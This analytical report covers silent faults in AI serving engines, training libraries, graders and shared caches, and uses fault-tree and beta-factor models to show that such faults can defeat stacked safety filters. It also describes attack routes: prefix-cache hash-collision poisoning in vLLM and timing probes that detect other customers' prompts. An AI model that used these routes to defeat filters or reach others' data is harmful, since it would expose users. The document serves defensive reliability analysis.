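The gateway fault raised customers' costs without changing the answers. LiteLLM's developers report that it stopped Claude Code sessions from reusing most of their cached work. Among the customers who reported the fault, the share of requests that could use the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled.

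Gu and colleagues classified 70 silent errors that developers of the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang had resolved. About 31% came from the engine's general logic, 26% from its definition of a particular model, 24% from GPU kernels, and 19% from rounding alone. An error in the definition of Gemma 3 affects only people who run Gemma 3, but an error in the engine's general logic could affect two filters built on different models.

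### What such a fault could do to a safeguard

Many content filters are themselves language models, and some output a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Losing one token may do little harm in an ordinary answer, but here it can reverse the result. If the filter gives "unsafe" a probability of 97% and the serving engine drops the most probable token, the filter outputs "safe". Reading the model's scores directly would avoid this bug, but wouldn't help if a faulty kernel made the scores wrong.

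Operators might notice a bug that lets harmful requests through a filter because it also blocks harmless ones. Suppose a filter checks a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a bug reverses 1% of its verdicts. Ten harmful requests get through, and the filter blocks 9,990 harmless ones, whose senders complain. Suppose instead that the engine sometimes returns stray characters, as Claude's did, and that the application treats any verdict it can't read as "safe". Harmful requests with unreadable verdicts get through, but the bug blocks no harmless ones, so nobody complains.

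How much a second filter on the same engine helps depends on which requests the fault affects. If the fault reverses verdicts at random, the second filter helps as much as one running on unrelated software would. If it persists across messages in a conversation, as the routing error did, both filters can fail on the same requests, and the second adds little. For a fault that depends on batch size, the benefit would probably fall between these two, because a busy period could trigger the fault in both filters at once.

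All this is hypothetical. Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu report no safeguard failures caused by serving bugs in their accounts of these incidents. This is only modestly reassuring, because safety evaluations were among the tests that missed the degradation of Claude in 2025. The safeguards may have been working normally, or the tests may not have been sensitive enough to detect a problem. Finding out would have required sending known harmful requests through the live filters while the bugs were active, and none of the three companies describes doing so.

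## Silent errors in training and numerical libraries

Anthropic could stop Claude from losing tokens by replacing the token-selection code, because the bug had not changed the models' weights. A bug in training software is harder to undo. Training adjusts the weights over many steps, and if a library miscalculates the adjustments, the error remains in the final weights. It then affects everyone who runs those weights, even on a bug-free serving engine.

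At each training step, the program gives the model a batch of example texts and calculates a loss, a number that rises as the model's predictions of the next token get worse. It then calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer, another part of the program, uses the gradient to adjust the weights. A bug in any of these calculations may raise no error, because the calculation still produces valid numbers. The loss usually still falls, since a partly wrong adjustment can improve the model.

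Installing a repaired library affects only later training. To remove the error from an existing model, the developer has to go back to weights saved before the error and repeat the training from there. Other people may have built models on the faulty one by then, and they would have to repeat their work too. Further training with correct software might reduce the damage but is not guaranteed to.

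### The average of two averages

A large batch can need more memory than a GPU has. Many programs therefore use gradient accumulation, which splits the batch into mini-batches, processes them one after another, and adds up their gradients before adjusting the weights. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, in the documentation for its widely used training code, gives the example of four mini-batches of eight texts each, which should have the same effect as one batch of 32.

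In several popular programs, training on a batch in smaller pieces (gradient accumulation) gave different results from training on the whole batch at once if the texts differed in length. A researcher named Zhaofeng noticed the error in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael Han then traced it to the way the programs averaged the loss in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). The Hans develop Unsloth, a package for fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model).

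Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all 100 tokens is

(10 × 3 + 90 × 1) ÷ 100 = 1.2

The faulty programs averaged each mini-batch separately and then averaged the two results:

(3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2

This gives both mini-batches equal weight, although one has nine times as many tokens. A token in the short mini-batch therefore counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The gradient has the same distortion, so the model learns too much from short texts relative to long ones.

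The Hans' proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be too low. If the short mini-batch above had an average loss of 1 and the long one 3, the correct average would be 2.8, but the faulty one would still be 2. In the Hans' experiments, though, the loss was always higher when they split the batch into more pieces.

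Both formulas give the same answer when the mini-batches have equal numbers of tokens. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) explain in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that the error got into so many programs because programmers reused pretraining code for fine-tuning. The code worked in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because software there packs the texts into blocks of equal length, but the answers used in fine-tuning vary in length. The Hans wrote that the problem also affected everyone's pretraining, but it would not have affected developers who packed texts this way.

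The fix is to count the tokens in the whole batch before dividing. Unsloth adopted it at once, and on October 17, 2024, the Hans reported that they had worked with Hugging Face to fix its training code. The reinforcement learning library verl didn't fix the error until November 2025. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, two other popular training programs, still had it when Limozin and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

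To test whether the error affected the weights, the Hans trained the same small set of add-on weights with different mini-batch sizes and compared the results with full-batch training. The L2 norm of the difference grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as they split the batch into more pieces, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. The error therefore did change the weights, but these numbers don't measure how much worse the model became. Limozin and colleagues later measured that on a model with 7 billion weights. Fixing the error raised its average test score from 48.3 to 49.1, about as much as the score varied between repeated runs, so the harm was probably small in that case.

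### Training examples that had no effect

A second bug in the same software did far more damage. Several training programs, including OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and Hugging Face's TRL, depend on DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library for training large models on many GPUs. DeepSpeed can save GPU memory by keeping the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory, but the gradients then have to be there too.

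A change to DeepSpeed in September 2024 caused the library, with certain settings, to copy only the gradient of the first mini-batch, so the optimizer never received the rest. If a program split each batch into eight mini-batches, seven eighths of the training examples had no effect on the weights, though the program still used the full amount of compute to process every example.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model with each bug fixed separately and then with both fixed. They ran each version three times and averaged the scores over six tests, mostly in mathematics.

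| Training program | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF with the averaging error fixed | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF with the DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| OpenRLHF with both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, which does not use DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

DeepSpeed's developers have accepted the repair, but it came about 19 months after the bug, and by then published results depended on the faulty version. Several research groups had proposed new ways of combining supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for correct answers. They reported that their methods outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. But the groups had built the new methods in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug could weaken only the ordinary fine-tuning. With correct software, ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0 on six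 mathematics tests, compared with the 53.2 reported for the best of the new methods.

This is a correlated failure in research, because studies that looked independent favored the new methods for the same wrong reason. Nobody can be sure how many studies the bug affected. One group had used OpenRLHF with the faulty setting, and another had copied that group's results for comparison. Two more had published too little about their fine-tuning for Limozin and colleagues to be certain whether the bug affected them. A fifth had a weak comparison because of poorly chosen training settings, which were unrelated to the bug.

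The bug may also have led researchers to underestimate Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model. The earlier papers gave it simplified instructions because it apparently could not follow the full ones. After correct fine-tuning, it followed them without difficulty.

Nobody has reported a content filter that this bug weakened, but it could happen. Suppose a company fine-tunes two filters with the faulty library, and each misses 3 harmful requests in 100 instead of 1. Even if their misses are independent, 9 harmful requests in 10,000 now get past both filters instead of 1. The number is higher if poor training also makes them miss the same kinds of request. Moving one filter to another serving engine would not help, because the error is in both filters' weights.

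### Weights that never changed

Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, describes a fault that stopped part of a model from learning. Simon was training a small network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder, on a MacBook's Apple GPU, and the loss stopped falling too early. Simon spent days changing settings and rewriting code, assuming the mistake was in the project's own code. Simon then inspected the weights and found that the decoder's were changing normally while the encoder's were still exactly at their starting values.

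The encoder's gradients were fine, and a simpler optimizer updated its weights correctly. The problem appeared only with Adam, a very common optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second to calculate how far to move the weight. For the encoder, the average of the squares was zero, which should be impossible when the gradients are nonzero.

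Simon had set the encoder's starting weights to a transposed copy of the decoder's, with rows and columns swapped. PyTorch transposes a table of numbers by changing the order in which it reads them, without moving them in memory. On Apple GPUs, two operations that Adam uses could not write to a table stored this way. They wrote the right answer to a temporary copy and never transferred it to the real table.

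One of these operations updates Adam's running average of squared gradients, and the other updates the weights. If only the first had failed, Adam would have divided by almost zero and made enormous, obvious changes to the weights. Because the second also failed, the weights stayed the same.

PyTorch 2.4 fixed both operations, and macOS 15 handles such tables itself. In PyTorch 2.10, the operations that fill a table with random numbers still had the same fault on older versions of macOS. No count of affected models exists, but developers seldom train large models on Apple GPUs, so the fault presumably spoiled mainly small experiments.

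Weights can also stop changing on the most powerful hardware. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes Amazon's system for checking training software. In one test, Adam stored the weights directly in bf16, the 16-bit format that also contributed to Claude's lost tokens. Near 0.02, bf16 can only store values about 0.00012 apart. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate in one step, and the test's learning rate was 0.000005, so the new value would round back to the old one. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step, 92% didn't, and the loss looked normal.

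### What the bug counts leave out

Researchers usually study software bugs by collecting user reports. To find the 929 inference-engine bugs discussed earlier, Liu and colleagues started with 2,488 closed reports that developers had labeled as bugs by December 1, 2024. They drew a random sample for each of the five engines, 958 reports in all, and discarded those that did not describe a bug in the engine. Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms, unexpected output 13%, and internal errors that produced no warning 1%. About 18% of the bugs that appeared while an engine was answering requests gave unexpected output.

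*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, using only closed reports with a bug label and a link to a fix. Crashes, incorrect results and failed installations were the most common symptoms. Wen and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2023) studied 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks and found that 24.3% gave incorrect results without a crash.

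All three samples undercount silent errors, since users often miss them or, like Simon, blame their own code at first. Wen and colleagues instead looked for problems directly. In September and October 2026, they tested three training frameworks on five recent models, comparing each part of the training with a trusted reference.

| Study | Bugs | Source | Crashes | Wrong without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
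| Liu and colleagues | 929 | Users' reports | 65% | 13% unexpected output, 1% silent internal errors |
| Yu and colleagues | 308 | Users' reports with repairs | Among the top three symptoms | Among the top three symptoms |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 | Repaired bugs | Not given | 24.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | 61 | Deliberate tests | Not given | 52% silent |

The last figure (32 of 61) shows how much ordinary monitoring can miss. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the system's whole-run tests for stalls and instability. The figure is not an estimate for training in general, because new models have unfamiliar parts that programmers have had little time to test, and the method was designed to find silent errors.

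One silent error involved OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each of its layers has 32 experts, blocks of weights that each process only some of the tokens. The program that loaded the weights swapped the rows and columns of one table in every expert. The tables were square, so the swap did not change their dimensions. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, as it does in a normal run. In another case, the program left out the token that marks the end of a reply when training GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model did not learn when to stop.

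Of the 61 problems, 27 were in the frameworks' dependencies, mostly in Megatron-LM or in packages that adapt new models to it. Yu and colleagues' sample of 308 bugs includes only nine from Megatron-LM, compared with 168 from DeepSpeed. The difference probably comes more from how the two projects label and close reports than from the quality of their code. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 known silent bugs from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, and found three new ones by testing the libraries' latest stable releases.

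Some errors also recurred across frameworks. When two of the frameworks in Wen and colleagues' tests exported Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, both omitted the same table of weights, so switching from one to the other would not have avoided the error. Liu and colleagues found that the mix of bug symptoms and causes was similar across the inference engines, with correlations above 0.5. This suggests that different teams make similar kinds of mistakes, but it doesn't mean that the engines contain the same bugs.

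### Shared evaluation software

Developers use test scores partly to decide whether a model is good or safe enough, and software calculates those scores. If several developers use the same faulty scoring program, their results can all be wrong in the same direction, even if they trained their models separately.

One well-documented silent error affected a test of ability. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes AI agents' scores on tests that include a simulated airline help desk. Yangze Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that HAL had graded only 51% of the conversations by an agent program called the Generalist. The rest had ended in a way that did not start the grader, and HAL recorded them as failures. HAL had graded 98% of the conversations by a rival program written for this test.

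HAL had run the same nine models with both programs, and the Generalist was 13 points behind. When Liu graded the missing conversations, the Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. The correction favored the Generalist with all nine models. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but as of November 3 they had not changed the scores.

Repeating a test with other models does not protect against this kind of error. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, reports an evaluation that used an outdated list of search tools. The evaluation found almost no difference between the conditions it compared, and got the same result with a second model and in three separate runs. The bug was in the evaluation program, so it affected every repetition.

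A similar error occurred in a safety evaluation, though only in one team's own program. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested four models for social bias in three agent frameworks. The program failed to show the models the list of possible answers, which included "unknown". No model ever chose "unknown", and this looked like severe bias. The researchers found the error by reading the exact text that the models had received. A second bug, in the code that read the models' answers, had inflated another result from 15 to 48 percentage points.

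There seems to be no documented case of one fault distorting several developers' safety results, and the cases above only suggest that it could happen. Suppose five developers use a shared grader that counts every answer it can't parse as a refusal, and each model really gives a harmful answer to 6% of dangerous requests. If the grader can't parse two thirds of those harmful answers, all five developers will measure 2%. They may take the agreement as confirmation, even though it comes from the shared grader.

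## Caches and shared connections that mix users' data

A fault in a cache can give one person another person's data, whereas the faults in serving engines and training libraries gave people bad answers to their own questions.

A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to produce them again. Programs reuse connections for a similar reason. Opening a connection takes several messages, so a busy server keeps a set of open connections, called a connection pool, and lends one to each request. Both kinds of reuse are safe only if each result or reply goes to a requester entitled to it. A cache normally keeps track of this by filing each result under a label called a key. A connection may rely only on the order of messages, matching the first reply to the first request, the second reply to the second, and so on. If the program loses count, it can't tell whose reply it is reading.

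### ChatGPT on March 20, 2023

That Monday, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The company traced this to redis-py, an open-source Python library for communicating with Redis, which keeps frequently needed data in memory. ChatGPT's servers stored user information in Redis to avoid querying the main database for every request.

With invented users, the fault worked like this:

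1. The server borrows a connection from the pool and asks Redis for Ann's chat titles.
2. Something cancels the request after the server has sent it but before the server has read the reply. Perhaps Ann closed the page.
3. redis-py puts the connection back in the pool as if the exchange were over, although Ann's titles are still on their way.
4. The server borrows the same connection to ask for Ben's titles. It reads the first reply it finds, which is Ann's.

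Ben's own reply is now left over, so the next person gets it. In *Off by 1*, drago-balto, the programmer who reported the bug, noted that it could occur with any Redis command.

| Request on the connection | Reply that the server reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's chat titles | None, because something cancelled the request | Ann has left |
| Ben's chat titles | Ann's chat titles | Ben sees Ann's titles |
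| Cara's chat titles | Ben's chat titles | Cara sees Ben's titles |
| Dan's payment details | Cara's chat titles | Error |

Dan gets an error because the server needs payment details and can't process a list of titles. *Fix handling of CancelledError*, a repair that another redis-py user proposed, gives a real example. A program cancelled a "ping", which tests whether Redis is responding, and then checked whether a certain item existed. It should have received a number, but it read the leftover "PONG" and stopped with an error. According to OpenAI, most of ChatGPT's mix-ups ended this way, and the user had to try again. But when the leftover reply happened to be the right type of data, the program accepted it, because it checked only the form of the data and Ann's titles have the same form as Ben's.

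At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Until 10 a.m., subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid service, who opened their subscription management page might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiration date and the last four digits of the card number. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people. OpenAI said the bug may have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active in those nine hours, but it believed the number whose data anyone actually saw was extremely low.

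OpenAI sent redis-py's maintainers a patch and searched its logs for the affected users. It also added a check that data returned by Redis belongs to the user who requested it. The check was probably the most useful repair, because it stops misdelivered replies regardless of which bug caused them.

### An incomplete repair, and a defect that others shared

A programmer called ikonst had already raised this weakness with redis-py's developers in December 2022, arguing that it is "fundamentally unsafe" to keep using a connection after an interruption, because the program can't know how much it has sent or read.

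The first repair after the ChatGPT incident was incomplete. OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) shows that versions 4.3.6, 4.4.3 and 4.5.3 changed only the handling of pipelines, which are groups of commands sent together. On March 25, drago-balto's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open* (2023) reported that the problem remained in 4.5.3. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023) lists the second flaw, which affected single commands, as fixed in 4.4.4 and 4.5.4, so anyone who stayed on the 4.3 series and installed 4.3.6 still had that flaw.

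OpenAI wrote that the bug appeared only in redis-py's code for clusters, which are several copies of Redis working together. The bug reports and the OSV entries describe a broader fault in asynchronous commands, which let a program do other work while it waits for a reply. The broader description is probably right, since the second fix was to ordinary single commands. If so, every program that sent asynchronous commands through an affected version had the defect. The affected versions went back to 4.2.0.

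Yet no other service seems to have publicly reported a leak of users' data from this bug. Other programmers did report mixed-up replies, but as errors in their own programs. The number of cancellations may explain much of the difference. Take a service that sends Redis 100 million requests a day and cancels one in ten million during the short gap between sending and reading. That corrupts ten connections a day. If each one misdelivers a single reply, and nine in ten of those cause an error, one user a day sees someone else's data, and the operator may never hear of it. If a change to the server then makes cancellations a thousand times as common, a thousand users a day see it. The library is the same before and after. (These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did say that some leaks might have occurred before March 20, though it had confirmed none.)

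The harm also depends on what data is stored. If a program keeps only weather forecasts in Redis, the same mix-up shows someone the wrong city's forecast. The flaw's official severity score was 3.7 out of 10, which OSV labels "low". A score for the whole library can't reflect what one operator keeps in its cache or how often it cancels requests.

This fault could make a content filter pass harmful requests, though no such case is on record. If an application stored its filter's verdicts in Redis as "safe" or "unsafe", a misdelivered verdict would not cause an error, because every verdict has the same form. On a connection that is off by one, each request would get the verdict on the previous request. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and requests arrived in random order, 99.9% of the harmful ones would come straight after a harmless one and pass as "safe". A second filter wouldn't help if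 its verdicts came back over the same connection.

### How serving engines reuse a model's work

Serving engines also keep a key-value cache of intermediate results. In most language models, the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prefix caching can reuse them for any request with the same opening. This doesn't change the model's answers if it is done correctly.

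Cloudflare is an internet infrastructure company whose Workers AI service runs open models for customers. Its *Powering the agents* explains that in a long conversation the user's program resends the whole history at every turn, although usually only the last few lines are new. With prefix caching, the engine processes only the new lines, which can save a lot of computation.

vLLM recognizes a repeated opening by the fingerprints, or hashes, of its blocks. There are far more possible texts than fingerprints, so two different blocks can have the same one, which programmers call a hash collision. The engine then continues one user's request from results it computed for some other text.

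An accidental collision is very unlikely. A vLLM advisory on the website of Luxembourg's computer security center, CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages and an average prompt of 300 tokens. The estimate is easy to reproduce. At 16 tokens to a block, a prompt has 18.75 blocks on average, and the cache holds about 940,000. A 64-bit fingerprint has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. The chance that any of a new prompt's blocks matches the fingerprint of an unrelated stored block is therefore

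18.75 × 940,000 ÷ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1 in 1 trillion

A service with a billion requests a day would have one such accident about every three years.

The calculation assumes that fingerprints are spread evenly and that nobody is trying to make them match. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183* explains how Python 3.12 made the second assumption doubtful. vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which from that version on always gave the special value None the same fingerprint, and this made vLLM's fingerprints easier to predict. An attacker who knew a common prompt could look for another text with the same fingerprint and send it first, so that the engine stored the results for the attacker's text. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-25183* lists the flaw as fixed in vLLM 0.7.2 and gives no workaround for older versions.

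There seem to be no reports of anyone using this attack. It would have been efficient, though, because every request to a company's chatbot begins with the same standing instructions. One bad block in those instructions could have affected all the chatbot's users until the engine dropped the block from the cache. Two filters that ran on the same engine and began with the same instructions could also have reused the bad block.

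### Finding shared caches with a stopwatch

A cache can leak information even when it never returns the wrong item. If a service processes a prompt unusually fast, the prompt's opening is probably already in the cache. When all customers share one cache, a customer can infer from a fast response that someone else recently sent the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for prompt caches shared between accounts. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, once or several times. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time until the first token of the answer. For comparison, the attacker account also sent new random prompts, which couldn't be in any cache. The researchers collected 250 timings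 of each kind, in random order.

They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two curves:

D = the maximum, over all times t, of F_repeat(t) − F_new(t)

F_repeat(t) is the fraction of repeated prompts that have received a response by time t, and F_new(t) is the fraction for new prompts. D is the largest gap between the two curves. If 60% of the repeated prompts but only 10% of the new ones have a response within half a second, D is at least 0.5. Without a cache, the curves should differ only by chance. Gu and Li's team counted a cache as detected only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times in each set, D must be at least about 0.27 to meet that threshold.

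They ran the test first within one account, then between accounts in the same organization where possible, and finally between unrelated customers. Eight providers had caches, and seven of those shared at least one cache among all their customers.

| Who shared the cache | Where the audit found it |
|---|---|
| All customers | Llama models at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate; an OpenAI embedding model at OpenAI and Microsoft Azure |
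| Only users in the same organization | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |

An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, usually for search. OpenAI appears in both rows, so a single provider could separate its customers in one product but not in another.

The audit may have missed some caches, since it found none at DeepSeek, which had announced one. It also does not show that strangers could read each other's prompts. The testers knew exactly what the victim account had sent, while a real attacker would have to guess the opening of a private text and would learn only whether the guess was right. At most of the seven companies, a single response time was also not a reliable sign of a cache hit. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the results ranged from 0.70 at Lepton to 1.00 at Replicate. Still, an attacker who suspects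 that a company is using a particular document could test for it.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organizations. Separate caches make the service slower or more expensive, since each organization has to fill its own. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes a compromise called SafeKV, in which the engine tries to identify sensitive blocks and shares only the others. This keeps most of the speed, but the engine still shares any sensitive block it fails to identify.

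### Strangers' text in GLM-5.3's answers

From August 27 to September 9, 2026, answers from Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's Workers AI could include text from other customers' requests, in a confirmed leak through a key-value cache. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a mismatched setting that triggered a bug in SGLang. The details below come from Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), which draws on accounts by Cloudflare and SGLang's developers.

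Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes using one group of servers to process the prompt (prefill) and another to write the answer (decode). The first group must therefore send its key-value cache to the second. Another Cloudflare post from before the leak, *Smaller, faster, safer*, describes hundreds of requests sharing one physical cache. The engine divides this memory into pages and gives them to a new request when an old one ends. To save time, it doesn't erase the pages first, but relies on the new request to overwrite them.

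Cloudflare had set GLM-5.3 to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the prefill servers had room for only 681,280. The company knew about the gap before the launch but assumed that SGLang would reject any prompt too long for the cache with an error message. Instead, SGLang rejected the prompt internally by replacing it with a one-token placeholder. When prefill and decode ran on separate servers, they then processed the placeholder as a normal request. Prefill wrote only one page of the cache, but decode read every page reserved for the original prompt, and the other pages still held data left over from other people's requests. The customer received a fluent answer based partly on that data.

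All 155 such answers were to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, or roughly half a million English words. The requests looked like ordinary use of long texts, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug on purpose. Its tests before the launch had checked speed and status codes, which indicate whether a request succeeded, but not the text of the answers. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, points out that users got no error message because the faulty requests counted as successes. Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, raised the alarm on September 8, and Cloudflare fixed the problem the next day.

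As with redis-py, the program had abandoned a request without cleaning up after it, and a local setting determined who would notice. If an operator's cache was as large as the longest prompt they permitted, no prompt would be too long for the cache, even on the same version of SGLang. Operators who did all the work on one server weren't affected.

Someone else had reported the SGLang bug on July 6, more than seven weeks before the leak began, but described it as a bug that produced garbled output. That mistake is easy to make on a test server with a single user, because the leftover pages contain that user's own earlier requests and the answer just looks confused. It may therefore be worth checking garbled output from a serving engine for security problems as well as quality problems. Zhipu's engine also reused memory too early when it garbled GLM-5's answers, although the company reported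 no leak.

SGLang's developers then found related faults in the same part of the engine. If a request ends early while prefill is still sending its data, the late data can be written to pages that now belong to another user. Standard configurations had been vulnerable to this since early 2025. Version 0.5.21 protected installations using two of the three affected transfer programs, and 0.5.22 covered the third, with some further corrections due in 0.5.23. Cloudflare recommended 0.5.22 or newer, but 0.5.22 was also the last version with the flaw that let remote attackers run Python code.

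SGLang can also compare a checksum of the cache before and after the transfer, which should reveal some of these faults. The option is off by default because it slows the engine down, and it doesn't yet work with every model design.

### Reports about Claude in June 2026

Users have reported other leaks that no company has confirmed. In early June 2026 much of Anthropic's service went down, including Claude Code and five models. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”*, collected complaints from developers who said that Claude's API had sent them answers meant for other people. One screenshot showed Claude writing an article about sport in Colombia, which had nothing to do with the user's question.

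The article gives no confirmed cause. The caching fault in Claude Code that spring can't explain the complaints, because it made sessions lose their own earlier reasoning and never mixed users, and Anthropic had fixed it in April. A reply sent to the wrong user, as in the ChatGPT incident, would fit the complaints. A fault that deleted or damaged the question could also fit, since a model may then write fluently about something nobody asked for. To tell which happened, someone would have to find the customer who did ask about sport in Colombia, or trace the answer in Anthropic's logs.

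Several similar complaints during one outage make a leak more plausible than a single screenshot would, but people who read about a leak online are also more likely to interpret their own strange answers as leaked data. The security blog cside said it had seen screenshots and first-hand reports. It did not publish the screenshots because they appeared to contain other customers' prompts and answers, so outsiders can't check them.

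## Putting shared software into a fault tree

Analysts can correct a fault tree in two ways when two safeguards share software. They can add each known shared fault, such as a bug in the serving engine, to the tree as its own event. To account for unanticipated shared faults, they can assume that a fixed fraction of each safeguard's failures also affects the other.

### Giving the shared fault its own event

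Take again two filters on one serving engine that each miss 1% of harmful requests. Let A be a miss caused by the first filter's own weaknesses, B a miss caused by the second filter's, and C a fault in the engine that makes both filters pass everything. A harmful request gets past both if

(A or C) and (B or C)

which simplifies to

C or (A and B)

The engine fault alone therefore satisfies the AND gate. An analyst who calculates each filter's total miss rate and then multiplies the totals will overlook this, because the multiplication treats C as two independent faults, one in each filter.

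The correct calculation considers the two states of the engine separately:

P(both miss) = P(C) × P(both miss, given C) + P(no C) × P(both miss, given no C)

If the fault is active 0.1% of the time, each filter must miss about 0.9% of requests on its own to reach 1% overall. The result is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

or about 11 requests in 10,000.

The same approach works for larger trees. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) explains that once an analyst specifies whether each component shared by two fault trees has failed, the trees' remaining failures are independent. Each shared component doubles the number of combinations to consider, so 30 shared packages would have more than a billion, and vLLM lists dozens of dependencies. Analysts therefore use software to find the combinations that matter, or include separate events only for the few components they worry about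 most.

This method lets the analyst state each assumption separately. For a malicious release, P(C) is the chance that someone publishes one, times the chance that the company installs it, times the chance that its trigger occurs. The analyst can also model a fault that affects only one filter. If the other filter stays on an older version without the fault, a harmful request gets through during the fault only when that filter misses it for an unrelated reason. The first term in the calculation then falls from 0.001 to 0.001 × 0.009, or 9 in a million.

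### The beta factor

The usual shortcut for unlisted causes comes from nuclear safety. Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, introduced the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(common cause)

β = λ(common cause) ÷ λ

The model assumes that every common-cause event disables the whole group of redundant components. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems.

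If two safeguards each fail with probability Q, the probability that both fail is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.001081

which is about eleven times the 0.0001 that independence gives. It is nearly the same as the result for the engine fault, because that fault also caused a tenth of each filter's misses.

Adding a third safeguard on the same stack changes the square to a cube but leaves the first term unchanged. The table shows how many of a million harmful requests get past every safeguard if each safeguard misses 1% of them.

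| β | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Reduction from the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 198 | 101 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 1,081 | 1,001 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 3,049 | 3,000 | 2% |

With β at 0.1, the third safeguard stops only 80 of the 1,081 requests that got past the first two. A third safeguard independent of the others would stop all but 11.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of stacking safety techniques with an example in which each technique fails 1 time in 100. If five such techniques fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 10 billion. With a beta factor of 0.1, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000, however many techniques the developer added.

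Improving the filters themselves can also help very little. If better training cuts each filter's own misses from 0.9% to 0.09%, but the engine fault is still active 0.1% of the time, the number of requests that get past both filters falls only from 1,081 to 1,001 per million. Each filter now misses 0.19% in total, and the engine fault causes more than half of those misses, so β has risen from 0.1 to 0.53. An analyst who kept the old value would predict that only 193 requests per million get past both, about a fifth of the right number. The beta factor depends on how good the safeguards are as well as on what they share, so a value measured on one system may not suit another.

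A rough estimate of β can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a company can afford either a third filter on the same stack or better release testing that halves the shared faults. If β is 0.1, the testing removes about 500 of the 1,081 requests and the filter removes 80. If β is 0.01, the testing removes 50 of the 198 and the filter removes 97. The two options are equally good when β is about 0.02, so the company only needs to know whether β is above or below that value.

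### When a shared fault disables only part of the group

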